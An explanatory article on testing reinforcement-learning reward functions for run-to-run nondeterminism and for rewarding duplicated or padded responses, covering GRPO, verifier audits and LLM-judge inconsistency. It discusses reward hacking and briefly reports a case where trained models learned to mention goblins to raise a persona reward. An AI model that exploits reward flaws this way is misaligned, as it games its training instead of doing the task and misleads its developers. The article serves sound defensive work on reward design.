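# Testing reward functions in reinforcement-learning environments for nondeterminism, paid duplication and paid padding

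## What is a reward-property test?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The reward function is the software that produces the scores. A reward-property test checks that software, and a developer can run it before training any model. The developer takes a response, makes an edit whose correct effect on the score is known in advance, and compares the scores before and after.

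Three tests of this kind apply to almost any reward function. A developer can score the same response several times to see whether the score changes, repeat content already in the response to see whether the score rises, or add padding to see whether the score rises. No single paper appears to cover all three. The relevant work is spread across software testing, audits of automatic checkers, research on the biases of language models used as judges, and experiments on training with imperfect rewards.

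### Environments and reward functions

Barber and Denain, writing for the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use reinforcement-learning environments. In the usage they describe, an environment is the actions open to the model (running code, clicking buttons, searching documents) plus the surroundings that determine what each action does, such as a file system or a simulated website. A task adds a prompt and a grader. In one of their examples, a software repository contains a bug. The environment supplies the operating system and the tools, the prompt is a request to fix the bug, and the grader runs the repository's tests. Most mathematics problems hardly need an environment, since the model uses no tools.

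Traditional reinforcement-learning theory counts the reward function as part of the environment, whereas Barber and Denain attach it to the task. In Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1*, a software library previewed in July 2026, an environment consists of a taskset (the data, tools and scoring), a harness (the program that runs the model) and a runtime (the machine or sandbox where the work happens). In all three schemes, the reward function is the code, together with any model it calls, that turns a response into a number used in training. If the model acts over many turns, the code scores a trajectory, which is the full record of observations, actions, tool results and rewards in order.

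Prime Intellect's announcement contains a one-line reward function for a set of a hundred addition questions. It compares the text of the model's last reply with the stored answer. For the question "What is 2 + 2?", the reply "4" gets a reward of 1 and "The answer is 4" gets 0.

This reward function is a verifier, which checks a response against a reference answer, a test suite or a rule. Training on such automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) distinguish three kinds of verifier: answer checkers, which extract a final answer and compare it with a reference; checkers that execute the response as a program or proof; and language models that make the comparison. Any of them can reward a wrong response (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative).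 A text comparison gives a false negative, for example, when it rejects "0.5" because the reference is "1/2".

When quality is a matter of judgement, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score a response. The prompt may include a rubric, a list of criteria such as "uses plain language". Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a tutorial for the OpenEnv environment library, uses the word more broadly for any reusable piece of reward code, which can be a few lines of code or an LLM judge. The tutorial combines rubrics in weighted sums, such as 0.7 times the share of tests passed plus 0.3 times a style score.

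Here is an invented reward of that mixed sort, simple enough to work out by hand. The model receives the leaflet for a medicine and must list the side effects that the leaflet names. There are five, and the developer has stored them as reference facts. The reward function adds 0.1 for each sentence of the response that matches a reference fact, up to five sentences. It also sends the response to an LLM judge, which returns a score between 0 and 1, and adds half of that score:

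reward = 0.1 × (matching sentences, at most 5) + 0.5 × (judge's score)

A response that states two facts in two sentences and gets 0.6 from the judge earns 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The highest reward is 1. The formula has all three defects, though it looks sensible. Its rewards vary from run to run, and it rewards both duplication and padding.

### How a reward becomes a training signal

A reward on its own does not tell the training algorithm which way to push. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets the direction by comparison. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt (64 of them in the DeepSeekMath experiments), and the reward function scores each. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. As Gupta and Joshi write it:

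$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G) + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $G$ is the size of the group, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $A_i$ is the advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes four responses to the leaflet task, and each names two side effects. The judge gives three of them 0.6 and the fourth 0.62, so the rewards are 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. The mean is 0.5025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0043. With $\epsilon$ small enough to ignore, the first three responses each get an advantage of −0.58 and the fourth gets +1.73. Suppose instead that the fourth response names all five side effects, gets 0.6 from the judge like the others, and earns 0.8. The advantages are again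 −0.58 and +1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference, so a fluctuation of 0.02 in the judge's score reinforces the fourth response as strongly as naming three more side effects would.

*OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative to GRPO's usual loss, points out that the exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by $G - 1$ instead of $G$ gives −0.5 and +1.5, but the pattern stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes a related bias in GRPO, which gives larger advantages on questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because the spread of rewards there is small. Gupta and Joshi mention two variants that soften these effects. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups whose responses all earn the same reward, which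 carry no signal because every advantage in them is zero.

In the basic version of GRPO, where the reward comes at the end of the response, every token (a word or a piece of one) receives the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a sentence of filler in a well-rewarded response as much as the sentence that states the fact. Nothing in the formula separates deserved rewards from undeserved ones. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that the algorithms it compares treat the reward signal as fully reliable, although no one can guarantee that it is on complex tasks.

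### Reward hacking and the oracle problem

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the reward's designer wanted. It arises because a reward function measures a stand-in for the real goal, such as whether code passes tests rather than whether it works, and training strengthens whatever scores well on the stand-in. NIST, the US standards institute, treats preventing reward hacking as a matter of careful task design. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked robustness against it as the most important quality of a good environment. One asked for soundness, meaning that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked".

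A reward hack can be simple. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI built a reward model (a model trained to give scores) to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. Outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures scored higher than similar outputs without them. The trained models learned to mention creatures, and the behavior spread when OpenAI used their outputs to fine-tune other models.

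Ordinary software tests would be unlikely to catch a fault like that. An example test fixes one input and one expected output. For the leaflet reward, a careful developer might replace the judge with a stub that always returns 0.6, then check that no side effects earn 0.3, two earn 0.5 and five earn 0.8. The code passes all three checks with every defect still in place. Adding more examples is of limited help because training produces so many responses. The DeepSeekMath experiments used about 144,000 questions, so one pass at 64 responses per question would produce about nine million rewards, many for responses unlike any the developer had considered.

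In software testing, a test oracle is a way to decide whether an output is right, and the oracle problem is the lack of one. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, credit Elaine Weyuker with observing in 1982 that testers often have no practical oracle. Their example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. It is easy to check that the returned path exists, but in all but small networks, checking that no shorter path exists is about as hard as the original problem.

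Testing a reward function raises the same difficulty, because the reward function is itself supposed to be the oracle for the model's answers. A developer who had a program that gave the right reward for every possible response would use it as the reward function and have nothing left to test.

### Testing a rule in place of an answer

Two traditions in software testing work without an oracle by checking general rules. A tester can be certain that a rule should hold even when the right output for a given input is uncertain.

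Property-based testing goes back to *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), a tool of about 300 lines that tests Haskell programs. The programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, and QuickCheck tries it on 100 random inputs and reports any input that breaks it. A typical rule is that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. The paper also includes a false rule, that reversing two joined lists is the same as reversing each and joining them in the original order. In the sample output, QuickCheck finds a counterexample after one test. Programmers have since rebuilt QuickCheck for around 40 languages, and Hypothesis does the same kind of testing in Python.

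Two observations in the QuickCheck paper also apply to reward functions. Claessen and Hughes found pure functions, whose output depends only on their input, much easier to test than code with side effects, where the tester must also consider the state before and after. A reward function that calls a judge over a network is not pure. They also warn about the choice of test inputs. When they tested a function that inserts an item into a sorted list, 43 of the 100 random lists in one run were empty, so the test could easily have missed a bug that appeared only on longer lists. Tests of the leaflet reward can have the same problem. Repeating sentences cannot raise the matching part of the reward if the response names no side effect or has already reached the cap of five, so a thousand such responses would pass without showing how the code counts.

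Metamorphic testing, which Chen and colleagues proposed, starts from a test that has already passed. The tester changes the input and checks the new output against the old one. For example, if every link in a network runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, whatever that distance is. In Chen and colleagues' sample network, a faulty program returned 34 for one journey. Running the program on the return journey, and on the two legs of the route separately, exposed the fault.

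Another of their examples is closer to a reward test. Changing the order of two equations in a system cannot change the solution. Chen and colleagues wrote a faulty solver that correctly solves a set of three equations but reports no solution when two of them are swapped. Comparing the two results reveals the bug, but substituting the first solution back into the equations would not, because that solution is correct.

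A reward-property test combines metamorphic testing with property-based testing. Like a metamorphic test, it applies a defined edit to a response, and the edit's effect on the deserved reward is clear beforehand. It repeats this over a large number of varied inputs, as in property-based testing.

### The three properties

In plain words, the properties are these:

- Determinism: the same response to the same task gets the same reward every time.
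- No pay for duplication: repeating content already in the response does not raise its reward.
- No pay for padding: adding length without useful content does not raise the reward.

In the determinism test, the transformation changes nothing. The duplication and padding rules prohibit only increases in reward, since a reward function may well give a repetitive or bloated answer a lower score. How large an increase counts as a violation is a separate choice.

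These tests avoid the oracle problem because a developer can run them without knowing the right reward for a response. However, passing them proves little about correctness. A reward function that returned 0.5 for every response would satisfy all three properties, just as a function that leaves a list unchanged satisfies the rule about reversing it twice. The tests are useful for finding certain faults early and cheaply. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, and Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, of about $2,400 in computing per task during training. Scoring some stored responses a few more times should usually cost far less than that.

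The leaflet reward fails on determinism because its judge can give the same response different scores. Hugging Face warns users of such judges that "determinism is not free". If a response gets 0.6 on one call and 0.7 on the next, its reward moves from 0.50 to 0.55.

The reward function rewards duplication because its code counts matching sentences instead of different facts. If the response with two side effects repeats the sentence about nausea three more times, five sentences match. With the judge's score still at 0.6, the reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which is what a response with all five side effects would receive for the same judge's score. The cap of five sentences limits this gain but doesn't prevent it.

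Padding can raise the reward if this judge tends to give longer answers higher scores. For example, appending a paragraph on the importance of reading leaflets carefully might raise the judge's score from 0.6 to 0.8 and the reward by 0.1, as much as naming another side effect adds under the matching rule.

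## How is each property stated, and what counts as a violation?

Write the reward as R(x, y, w), where x is the task, y is the response and w is everything else that can vary between two calls to the reward function, such as an LLM judge's random choices or the load on a server. Determinism means that w makes no difference:

$$R(x, y, w) = R(x, y, w') \quad \text{for all } w, w'$$

For duplication and padding, the developer first specifies a family of transformations. A duplication family might be "repeat any one sentence one to three times at the end of the response", and a padding family might be "append any paragraph from this list of twenty". The rule then sets a ceiling on the reward of the edited response T(y):

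$$R(x, T(y)) \le R(x, y) + \tau \quad \text{for every } T \text{ in the family}$$

Here τ is the tolerance, the largest rise the test accepts. The formula is for a deterministic reward, so it omits w. For a noisy reward, R(x, y) means its average over w.

Two calls violate determinism if they have the same task and response but return different rewards. A transformation violates the ceiling if, for some task, applying it to a response raises the reward by more than the tolerance τ. In the leaflet example, repeating the sentence about nausea three times raised the reward from 0.5 to 0.8, which violates the ceiling for any τ below 0.3.

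### One-sided and two-sided rules

Determinism has to be stated as an equality because the two calls are interchangeable. If the second may not score higher than the first, the reverse must also hold, and only equal rewards satisfy both conditions. Padding is stated as an inequality, under which adding filler should not raise the reward. Removing filler may improve a response, so a reward function that scores the padded version lower may be working correctly, but an equality would report it as faulty.

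*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction in CheckList, a method for testing language software. Its invariance tests require an unchanged output. For example, replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline should not change the predicted sentiment. Its directional tests require only that the output not move the wrong way. One such test adds "You are lame." to a tweet, and the program fails if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 34.6% of the tests that added negative phrases, and Microsoft's failed 0.8%.

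A two-sided rule, or exact invariance, is right when neither version should score higher than the other. For example, "1/2" and "0.5" should get the same score, whichever the model wrote first. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) applies this rule to LLM judges, which should give a response the same score after it is reformatted or paraphrased. *reWordBench* (2025) requires only that reward models give similar scores. In practice, it checks whether the model still ranks two responses in the same order, because few rewrites preserve meaning exactly.

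Mathematics verifiers need two-sided tests because a test that checks only for increases in reward cannot detect a false negative. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) studied three popular rule-based verifiers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct responses. All three could pass padding and duplication tests despite these false negatives.

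The right rule also depends on what the reward should measure. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out in *SANE* that adding relevant detail should lower a concision score but raise a coverage score if the detail was missing. In the leaflet task, a sentence that names another side effect is not padding, however long it makes the response.

### Knowing the verdict in advance

The reliability of a test depends on its transformation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models and checked more than 900 of the reported violations by hand. Only about 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was the transformation, as when a misspelling meant to be harmless turned "capital" into "apitpul". Others arose because the test misjudged whether two free-text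 answers meant the same thing. Tests of a reward function avoid this second problem because they compare numbers.

Ludwick and Hsiao distinguish three conditions for a valid test case: the rule must suit the scorer, the edited text must contain the intended edit, and the rule must apply to that text. They had Claude Opus 5 write tests for five LLM-judge scorers and had GPT-5.2 check them. The rule suited the scorer in 81% of the designs. Of the cases written from those designs, 71% made the intended edit, and the rule applied to 99% of those. Multiplying these rates gives an overall validity rate of 57%. The figures depend on GPT-5.2's judgement, since no human panel checked them.

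Some transformations avoid most of this doubt because the way they are built determines their effect. For example, swapping two equations in a system doesn't change its solutions. *LGMT* (2026) derives edits to reasoning problems from the rules of first-order logic, and a sample of its violation reports suggested that few were false alarms.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) applies the same idea to verifiers of mathematical answers. Xin rewrites a reference answer in a way that cannot alter its meaning, such as adding a full stop or replacing one LaTeX command for a fraction with another. A verifier that rejects the rewritten answer produces a false negative, and nobody needs to judge the case. Xin also makes edits that must change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number, and a verifier that accepts the result produces a false positive. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, used GPT-4o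 to label responses as correct or incorrect, and compared its labels with human judgements on 1,000 examples.

One precaution in Xin's design that carries over to other reward tests is a contract for each verifier, which lists the kinds of answer it should handle. If a program is only meant to compare short strings, failing to find a boxed answer at the end of a long solution isn't a defect. Xin sorts 43 transformations into 14 categories, records in a matrix which categories each verifier's contract covers, and counts a rejection as a fault only when the contract covers that category. Xin concedes that these assignments are judgement calls and published the matrix so that others can dispute them.

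The second precaution is to count crashes separately from rejections. A verifier that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to have rejected them all. Xin therefore reports coverage, the share of inputs on which the verifier returns any verdict:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{n_{\text{accepted}} + n_{\text{rejected}}}{n}$$

A property test also needs to distinguish a parser crash from a legitimate score of 0. If the reward function gives 0 whenever its parser crashes, a padded response that causes a crash will pass the padding test even if the function would otherwise reward padding.

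### What Xin's audit found

Xin audited four verifiers on 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts. About 3,000 of the answers came from three mathematics datasets. Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the dataset answers, too few to test. Two of the verifiers are configurations of Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library. A third is a string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line of work, and the fourth is a cascade that compares answers first as text, then as numbers and then as symbolic expressions.

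| Verifier | Rewrites within contract | Accepted | Coverage | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

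Every rewrite in the table is correct, so a perfect verifier would accept 100%. An earlier account blamed LaTeX parsing when one evaluation program failed to match about 6% of reference answers with themselves. Xin found that much simpler things caused most of the failures in both Math-Verify configurations. For example, adding a full stop or a line break after the answer could turn an acceptance into a rejection. Normalising the text before the comparison should fix much of that. The cascade accepted every rewrite except when it crashed.

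The cascade also accepted wrong answers. Its numerical step allows a relative difference of 0.0001, which is exactly the difference between 10,000 and 10,001. When Xin added 1 to the reference answer, the cascade rejected every wrong answer if the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one if it was 10,000 or more. The other three verifiers rejected them all. The cascade's false-positive rate over the 1,287 cases was 16.0%, but this average doesn't show the threshold, and a test set with only reference answers below 10,000 would have missed the fault.

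The verifiers' percentages are not strictly comparable, because the contracts differ and each percentage covers a different set of rewrites. Xin nevertheless describes the gap of about 41 points between the best and worst verifiers as a spread on identical inputs. Without the synthetic answers, the gap shrinks to about 31 points and the cascade moves slightly ahead of the string normaliser. Xin tested only open-source verifiers and ran no training. The test also adds stray line breaks more often than models do, so the audit identifies faults but doesn't estimate how often a model would meet them or what it would learn from them.

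### Choosing a tolerance

If a reward is deterministic, a single score increase larger than the tolerance proves a violation, and the tolerance only needs to cover rounding error. Part of a noisy reward can often be tested the same way. For example, if the developer of the leaflet reward replaces the judge with a fixed score of 0.6, a single pair of responses reveals the duplication fault in the matching code.

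It is safer to set the tolerance at the largest gain that would be harmless in training, and to reduce noise by averaging, than to widen the tolerance to allow for noise. Ludwick and Hsiao's rules include an allowance for noise, for instance, but a noisier judge needs a larger allowance, which hides larger gains. In the leaflet task, a tolerance of 0.1, the figure in CheckList, would let padding raise the reward as much as naming another side effect does. The largest harmless gain may be very small, because GRPO can magnify small differences when the rewards in a group are nearly tied.

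### Deciding when the reward is noisy

*Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, notes that a statistical test cannot decide whether a single case has passed. The developer therefore needs to score a set of responses, each with and without the padding, and look at the average rise in score.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two language models on the same questions. It also works for padded and original versions of the same responses. Miller's version looks for differences in either direction. For a one-sided test it becomes:

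$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

- n is the number of pairs, and δ is the gain the test should be able to detect.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the noise in the padded and original rewards, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of times the developer scores each version.
- ω² measures how much the true gain varies from one response to another.
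- z_α is 1.645 if the test may give a false alarm 5% of the time, and z_β is 0.842 if it should detect a gain of δ 80% of the time (80% power).

Suppose the leaflet judge's score has a standard deviation of 0.1 when it scores the same response repeatedly. The reward includes half of that score, so its standard deviation is 0.05 and its variance is 0.0025. The developer wants to detect a padding gain of 0.05, scores each version once, and assumes that every response gains the same amount, so that ω² is zero. The calculation is then

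$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times (0.0025 + 0.0025)}{0.05^2} \approx 12.4$$

which means 13 pairs. The average rise over 13 pairs has a standard error of about 0.02, and the test reports a violation if the average exceeds 1.645 times that, or about 0.032. This assumes a tolerance of zero and a known noise level. Estimating the noise from the same 13 pairs would call for one or two more. A tolerance of 0.025 would halve the distance between the gain and the limit and raise the requirement to 50 pairs.

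Pairing each response with its own padded version greatly reduces the scoring needed, because differences in quality between responses cancel out. If the developer instead compared a padded set of responses with a separate unpadded set, those differences would add to the noise. Each set would need 124 responses if the true rewards had a standard deviation of 0.15.

The figure of 13 depends on two assumptions. One is that the noise in different scores is independent. Ten padded versions of one response are not ten independent pairs, and responses to the same leaflet may also share peculiarities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset with many questions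 per passage.

The other assumption is that every response gains equally. This cannot be exactly true when the judge's scores stop at 1, because a response that already scores 0.95 can gain at most 0.05. If the true gains had a standard deviation of 0.05, the test would need 19 pairs. Scoring each version many times would reduce the judge's noise but not the variation between responses, so the developer would still need at least seven different responses.

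The formal rule covers every response, but the statistical test checks only the mean, so it can also miss violations. If padding raises the reward by 0.1 for half the responses and lowers it by 0.1 for the rest, the average gain is zero, but a model could still learn to pad where padding raises the reward. Developers should look at different kinds of response separately and rescore the pairs with the largest rises. They should replace the old scores with the new ones, because the largest rises in any noisy set are partly due to chance.

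Failing to find a violation is weak evidence that there isn't one. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a non-significant result does not establish that an effect is zero. With 13 pairs, the leaflet test would detect a gain of 0.02 only about a quarter of the time. It is more informative to calculate the range from 1.645 standard errors below the average rise to 1.645 above it. The average gain violates the rule if the whole range lies above the tolerance, and is acceptable if the whole range lies below it. For example, with 13 pairs, a tolerance of 0.02 and an average rise of 0.01, the range runs from about −0.02 to 0.04, so the developer needs more pairs to decide.

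The developer can check the procedure itself with a null test, which is *A Calibrated Instrument*'s term for comparing two samples that have no true difference. The developer scores each unedited response twice and treats the second score as if it came from a padded version. With a tolerance of zero, the procedure should report a violation about 5% of the time. If it reports violations much more often than that, the noise estimate or the independence assumption is wrong.

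### Testing many transformations at once

A padding family may contain dozens of transformations, and each test can give a false alarm. Even if there is nothing to find, 60 tests at the 5% level produce about three false alarms on average (*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, 2026).

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes two corrections that limit the chance of even one false alarm. Both use p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if the transformation had no effect. The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. The Holm correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with 0.05/(m − i + 1), stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. Suppose three kinds of padding give p-values of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040. Under Bonferroni, the limit is 0.0167, so only the first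 result is reported. Under Holm, the limits are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three are reported.

The count m has to cover every test the developer ran, even those that found nothing. Stricter limits also require more data. With 60 transformations under Bonferroni, the leaflet test needs 32 pairs for each transformation instead of 13.

*Why Prompt Optimization Works* uses a looser alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported violations. This suits a first search through many kinds of padding, because the developer can check for false alarms by scoring the reported pairs again.

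Rescoring removes false alarms caused by noise, but it does not fix a faulty transformation, so someone still has to read the edited responses. Cho and colleagues reran the failed tests until each had ten runs. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 46% of the false alarms caused by a faulty transformation failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real faults.

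## How do you test whether a reward is deterministic?

Determinism is the easiest of the three properties to check, because the developer doesn't have to edit the response. But many causes of variation act only under certain conditions. A reward function can return the same number a hundred times on an idle laptop and still vary in a training run, where many copies of it share heavily loaded machines.

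### Why the same response gets different rewards

An LLM judge usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different scores. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the judge always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same score.

Setting a language model's temperature to 0 often doesn't make its output deterministic. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

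The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding discards the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the GPU programs that do the arithmetic split long sums differently for different batch sizes. When the server gets busier, the batch size changes and the token probabilities shift slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, this shift can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it can then differ. A judge that writes out its reasoning before the score has many chances to diverge.

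Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel processors finish, a common explanation for nondeterminism, usually plays no part. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times, gave results identical to the last bit. Repeated calls to an idle server may therefore give identical results. *Vosti* (2026) lists other ways a server can change the arithmetic, such as splitting a long prompt into chunks or reusing stored calculations for the start of a prompt. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the GPUs also matter.

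A reward function that calls no model can also be nondeterministic. Its code may use random numbers without setting a seed, for example to choose which ten of a hundred hidden tests to run. It may also loop over an unordered collection, such as a Python set of strings. By default, Python hashes strings differently each time it starts, so the set's order can change after a restart. If the leaflet reward copied its reference facts from such a set into the judge's prompt, the prompt could change after every restart.

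Time limits make the verdict depend on speed. If a correct program needs nine seconds on an idle machine and the limit is ten, it can fail when other jobs slow the machine down. A test that compares today's date with a fixed expiry date can change its result once that date passes. Tests that download a package or fetch a web page depend on a server that the developer doesn't control. Parallel workers may write to the same temporary file or database, so that one response affects the result of another. Any of these causes can make a test flaky, which is software engineers' term for a test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code.

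### A ladder of repeat tests

A developer can separate the causes by changing one condition at a time.

| Step | What changes | What can show up |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat in one process | Nothing | Judge sampling, unseeded random numbers, unreliable network calls |
| Repeat in a fresh process | The program restarts before each call | Order of unordered collections, seeds taken from the clock, data left in memory |
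| Shuffle the batch | Order of the responses, and of the tests within a suite | Files or settings left behind by an earlier response |
| Run under parallel load | As many workers as in training | Time limits, shared files, the judge server's batch size |
| Run on another machine | Hardware, software versions, time zone, network access | Anything that the first machine happened to supply |

It helps to run the steps twice, once with recorded judge replies and once with the live judge, because the judge's noise can otherwise hide a fault in the code. The fourth step needs follow-up because several causes can act at once. If the reward stops changing when each worker gets its own directory, the workers were sharing files. If it stops changing when the time limit is raised, slow runs were exceeding the limit. As with parser crashes, the developer should log time-outs and network errors separately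 from ordinary failures.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, covered several of these steps. They took 1,929 recorded evaluations from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, and reran the tests on each code change. They ran each evaluation three times with four CPUs and three times with a quarter of one CPU, each time in a fresh container without network access. Only two evaluations, both on the same task, gave mixed results, and they were also the only two whose majority verdict changed with less CPU. None of the runs reached its time limit, so the experiment provides little evidence about rewards with tight limits.

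Changes in the environment had a larger effect. In 23 cases, all six reruns contradicted the recorded verdict. Nine of these involved tests that fetch a web address, which the isolated containers could not reach. Seven followed a revision of the list of required tests. The other seven, all on one Django task, had no clear cause and did not recur on a second machine. Rebuilding the container images changed another 16 majority verdicts. A developer who repeated the tests only on the first machine would have found just two unstable evaluations.

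Reruns may find more unstable tasks if they also vary the random seed and shuffle the test order. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the reference solution to each candidate coding task three times, with different seeds and shuffled test orders, and discarded every task whose test results were not identical across runs. This removed 6.8% of tasks from the SWE-Gym dataset and 9.4% from SWE-rebench. Most of the discarded SWE-Gym tasks had tests that depended on the order of a set, random hashing or time zones. Counted by task, Ding and colleagues' figure is much lower, at one unstable task in 200, but they used different tasks and did not set out to vary seeds or test order.

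*Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, retried a sample of failed baseline runs with fewer jobs running at once. About one in five then succeeded.

Running each test alone can hide flakiness. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) covers 137 Python tests that earlier researchers had labelled flaky. The experimenters ran each test alone up to 100 times, both normally and while a tool called Shaker put the machine under stress. Only 45.3% of the tests changed result under either method. Some may have needed the original hardware. Others may have depended on tests that ran before them in the full suite, in which case repeating them alone would never make them fail. The repeat test should therefore run the whole suite, as training will.

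### Why a cache can hide the noise

Many systems save money by caching the judge's replies and reusing them when the same prompt comes in again. Suppose the leaflet judge gives a response 0.7 on the first call and would have given it 0.6 on the second. With a cache, all ten calls in a repeat test return 0.7, so the test passes even though the judge scored the response only once.

The stored score is still random, which matters because most responses in training are new and each gets a newly sampled score from the judge. Two responses that differ by one space can get different scores just because the judge is noisy, and GRPO will train on the difference as if it were real. Padding tests have the same problem, because the original and the padded version have separate cache entries, each holding one noisy score.

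The developer should therefore turn the cache off during the test, then check that ten scorings produced ten calls in the judge's log. If the cache can't be turned off, giving each call a different cache key has the same effect, as long as the key isn't part of the prompt.

### How inconsistent LLM judges are

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. In one benchmark, MT-Bench, the judge reads two chatbot conversations and picks the better one or declares a tie. The most consistent judge there, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Its Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56. It reached 0.79 on the simpler question of whether a summary was consistent with its source article. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.27 on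 the conversations and 0.33 on the summaries.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used more repeats on fewer tasks. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared a pair of answers for each of 29 tasks, repeating every comparison 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that task. At temperature 0, with ten repeats, the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan randomised which answer came first, so the calls were not identical, and some of the changes in verdict may reflect a preference for the first or second position.

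Yagubyan also had the models score single answers from 1 to 10, which is closer to how a reward function uses a judge and avoids the problem of order. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, or about 0.07 on the leaflet judge's scale of 0 to 1. The leaflet reward counts half of the judge's score, so its standard deviation would be about 0.03, compared with the 0.05 assumed in the earlier calculations. Both models are old, so newer judges may well do better or worse.

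In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge. One of the 11 judges became fully deterministic at temperature 0. Because the effect differs so much between models, developers need to test their own judge with the settings they will use in training.

### How many calls it takes

Suppose a reward is either 0 or 1, and a share p of the calls on one response return the less common verdict. The chance that n independent calls all agree is

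$$P(\text{all agree}) = (1-p)^n + p^n$$

If a reward function returns one of two values, and the less common value appears on 5% of calls, ten calls all agree with probability 0.95¹⁰ + 0.05¹⁰, or about 60%. A developer who stops at ten calls will therefore usually conclude that the reward is deterministic. A 95% chance of seeing a disagreement takes 59 calls, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05 (the second term is negligible by then). If the less common value appears on only 1% of calls, it takes 299.

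Spreading the calls over many responses helps because the noise is usually uneven. On about 28% of Yagubyan's tasks, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority, while on a similar share all the verdicts agreed. Testing only one of those stable tasks would have missed the noise in the others.

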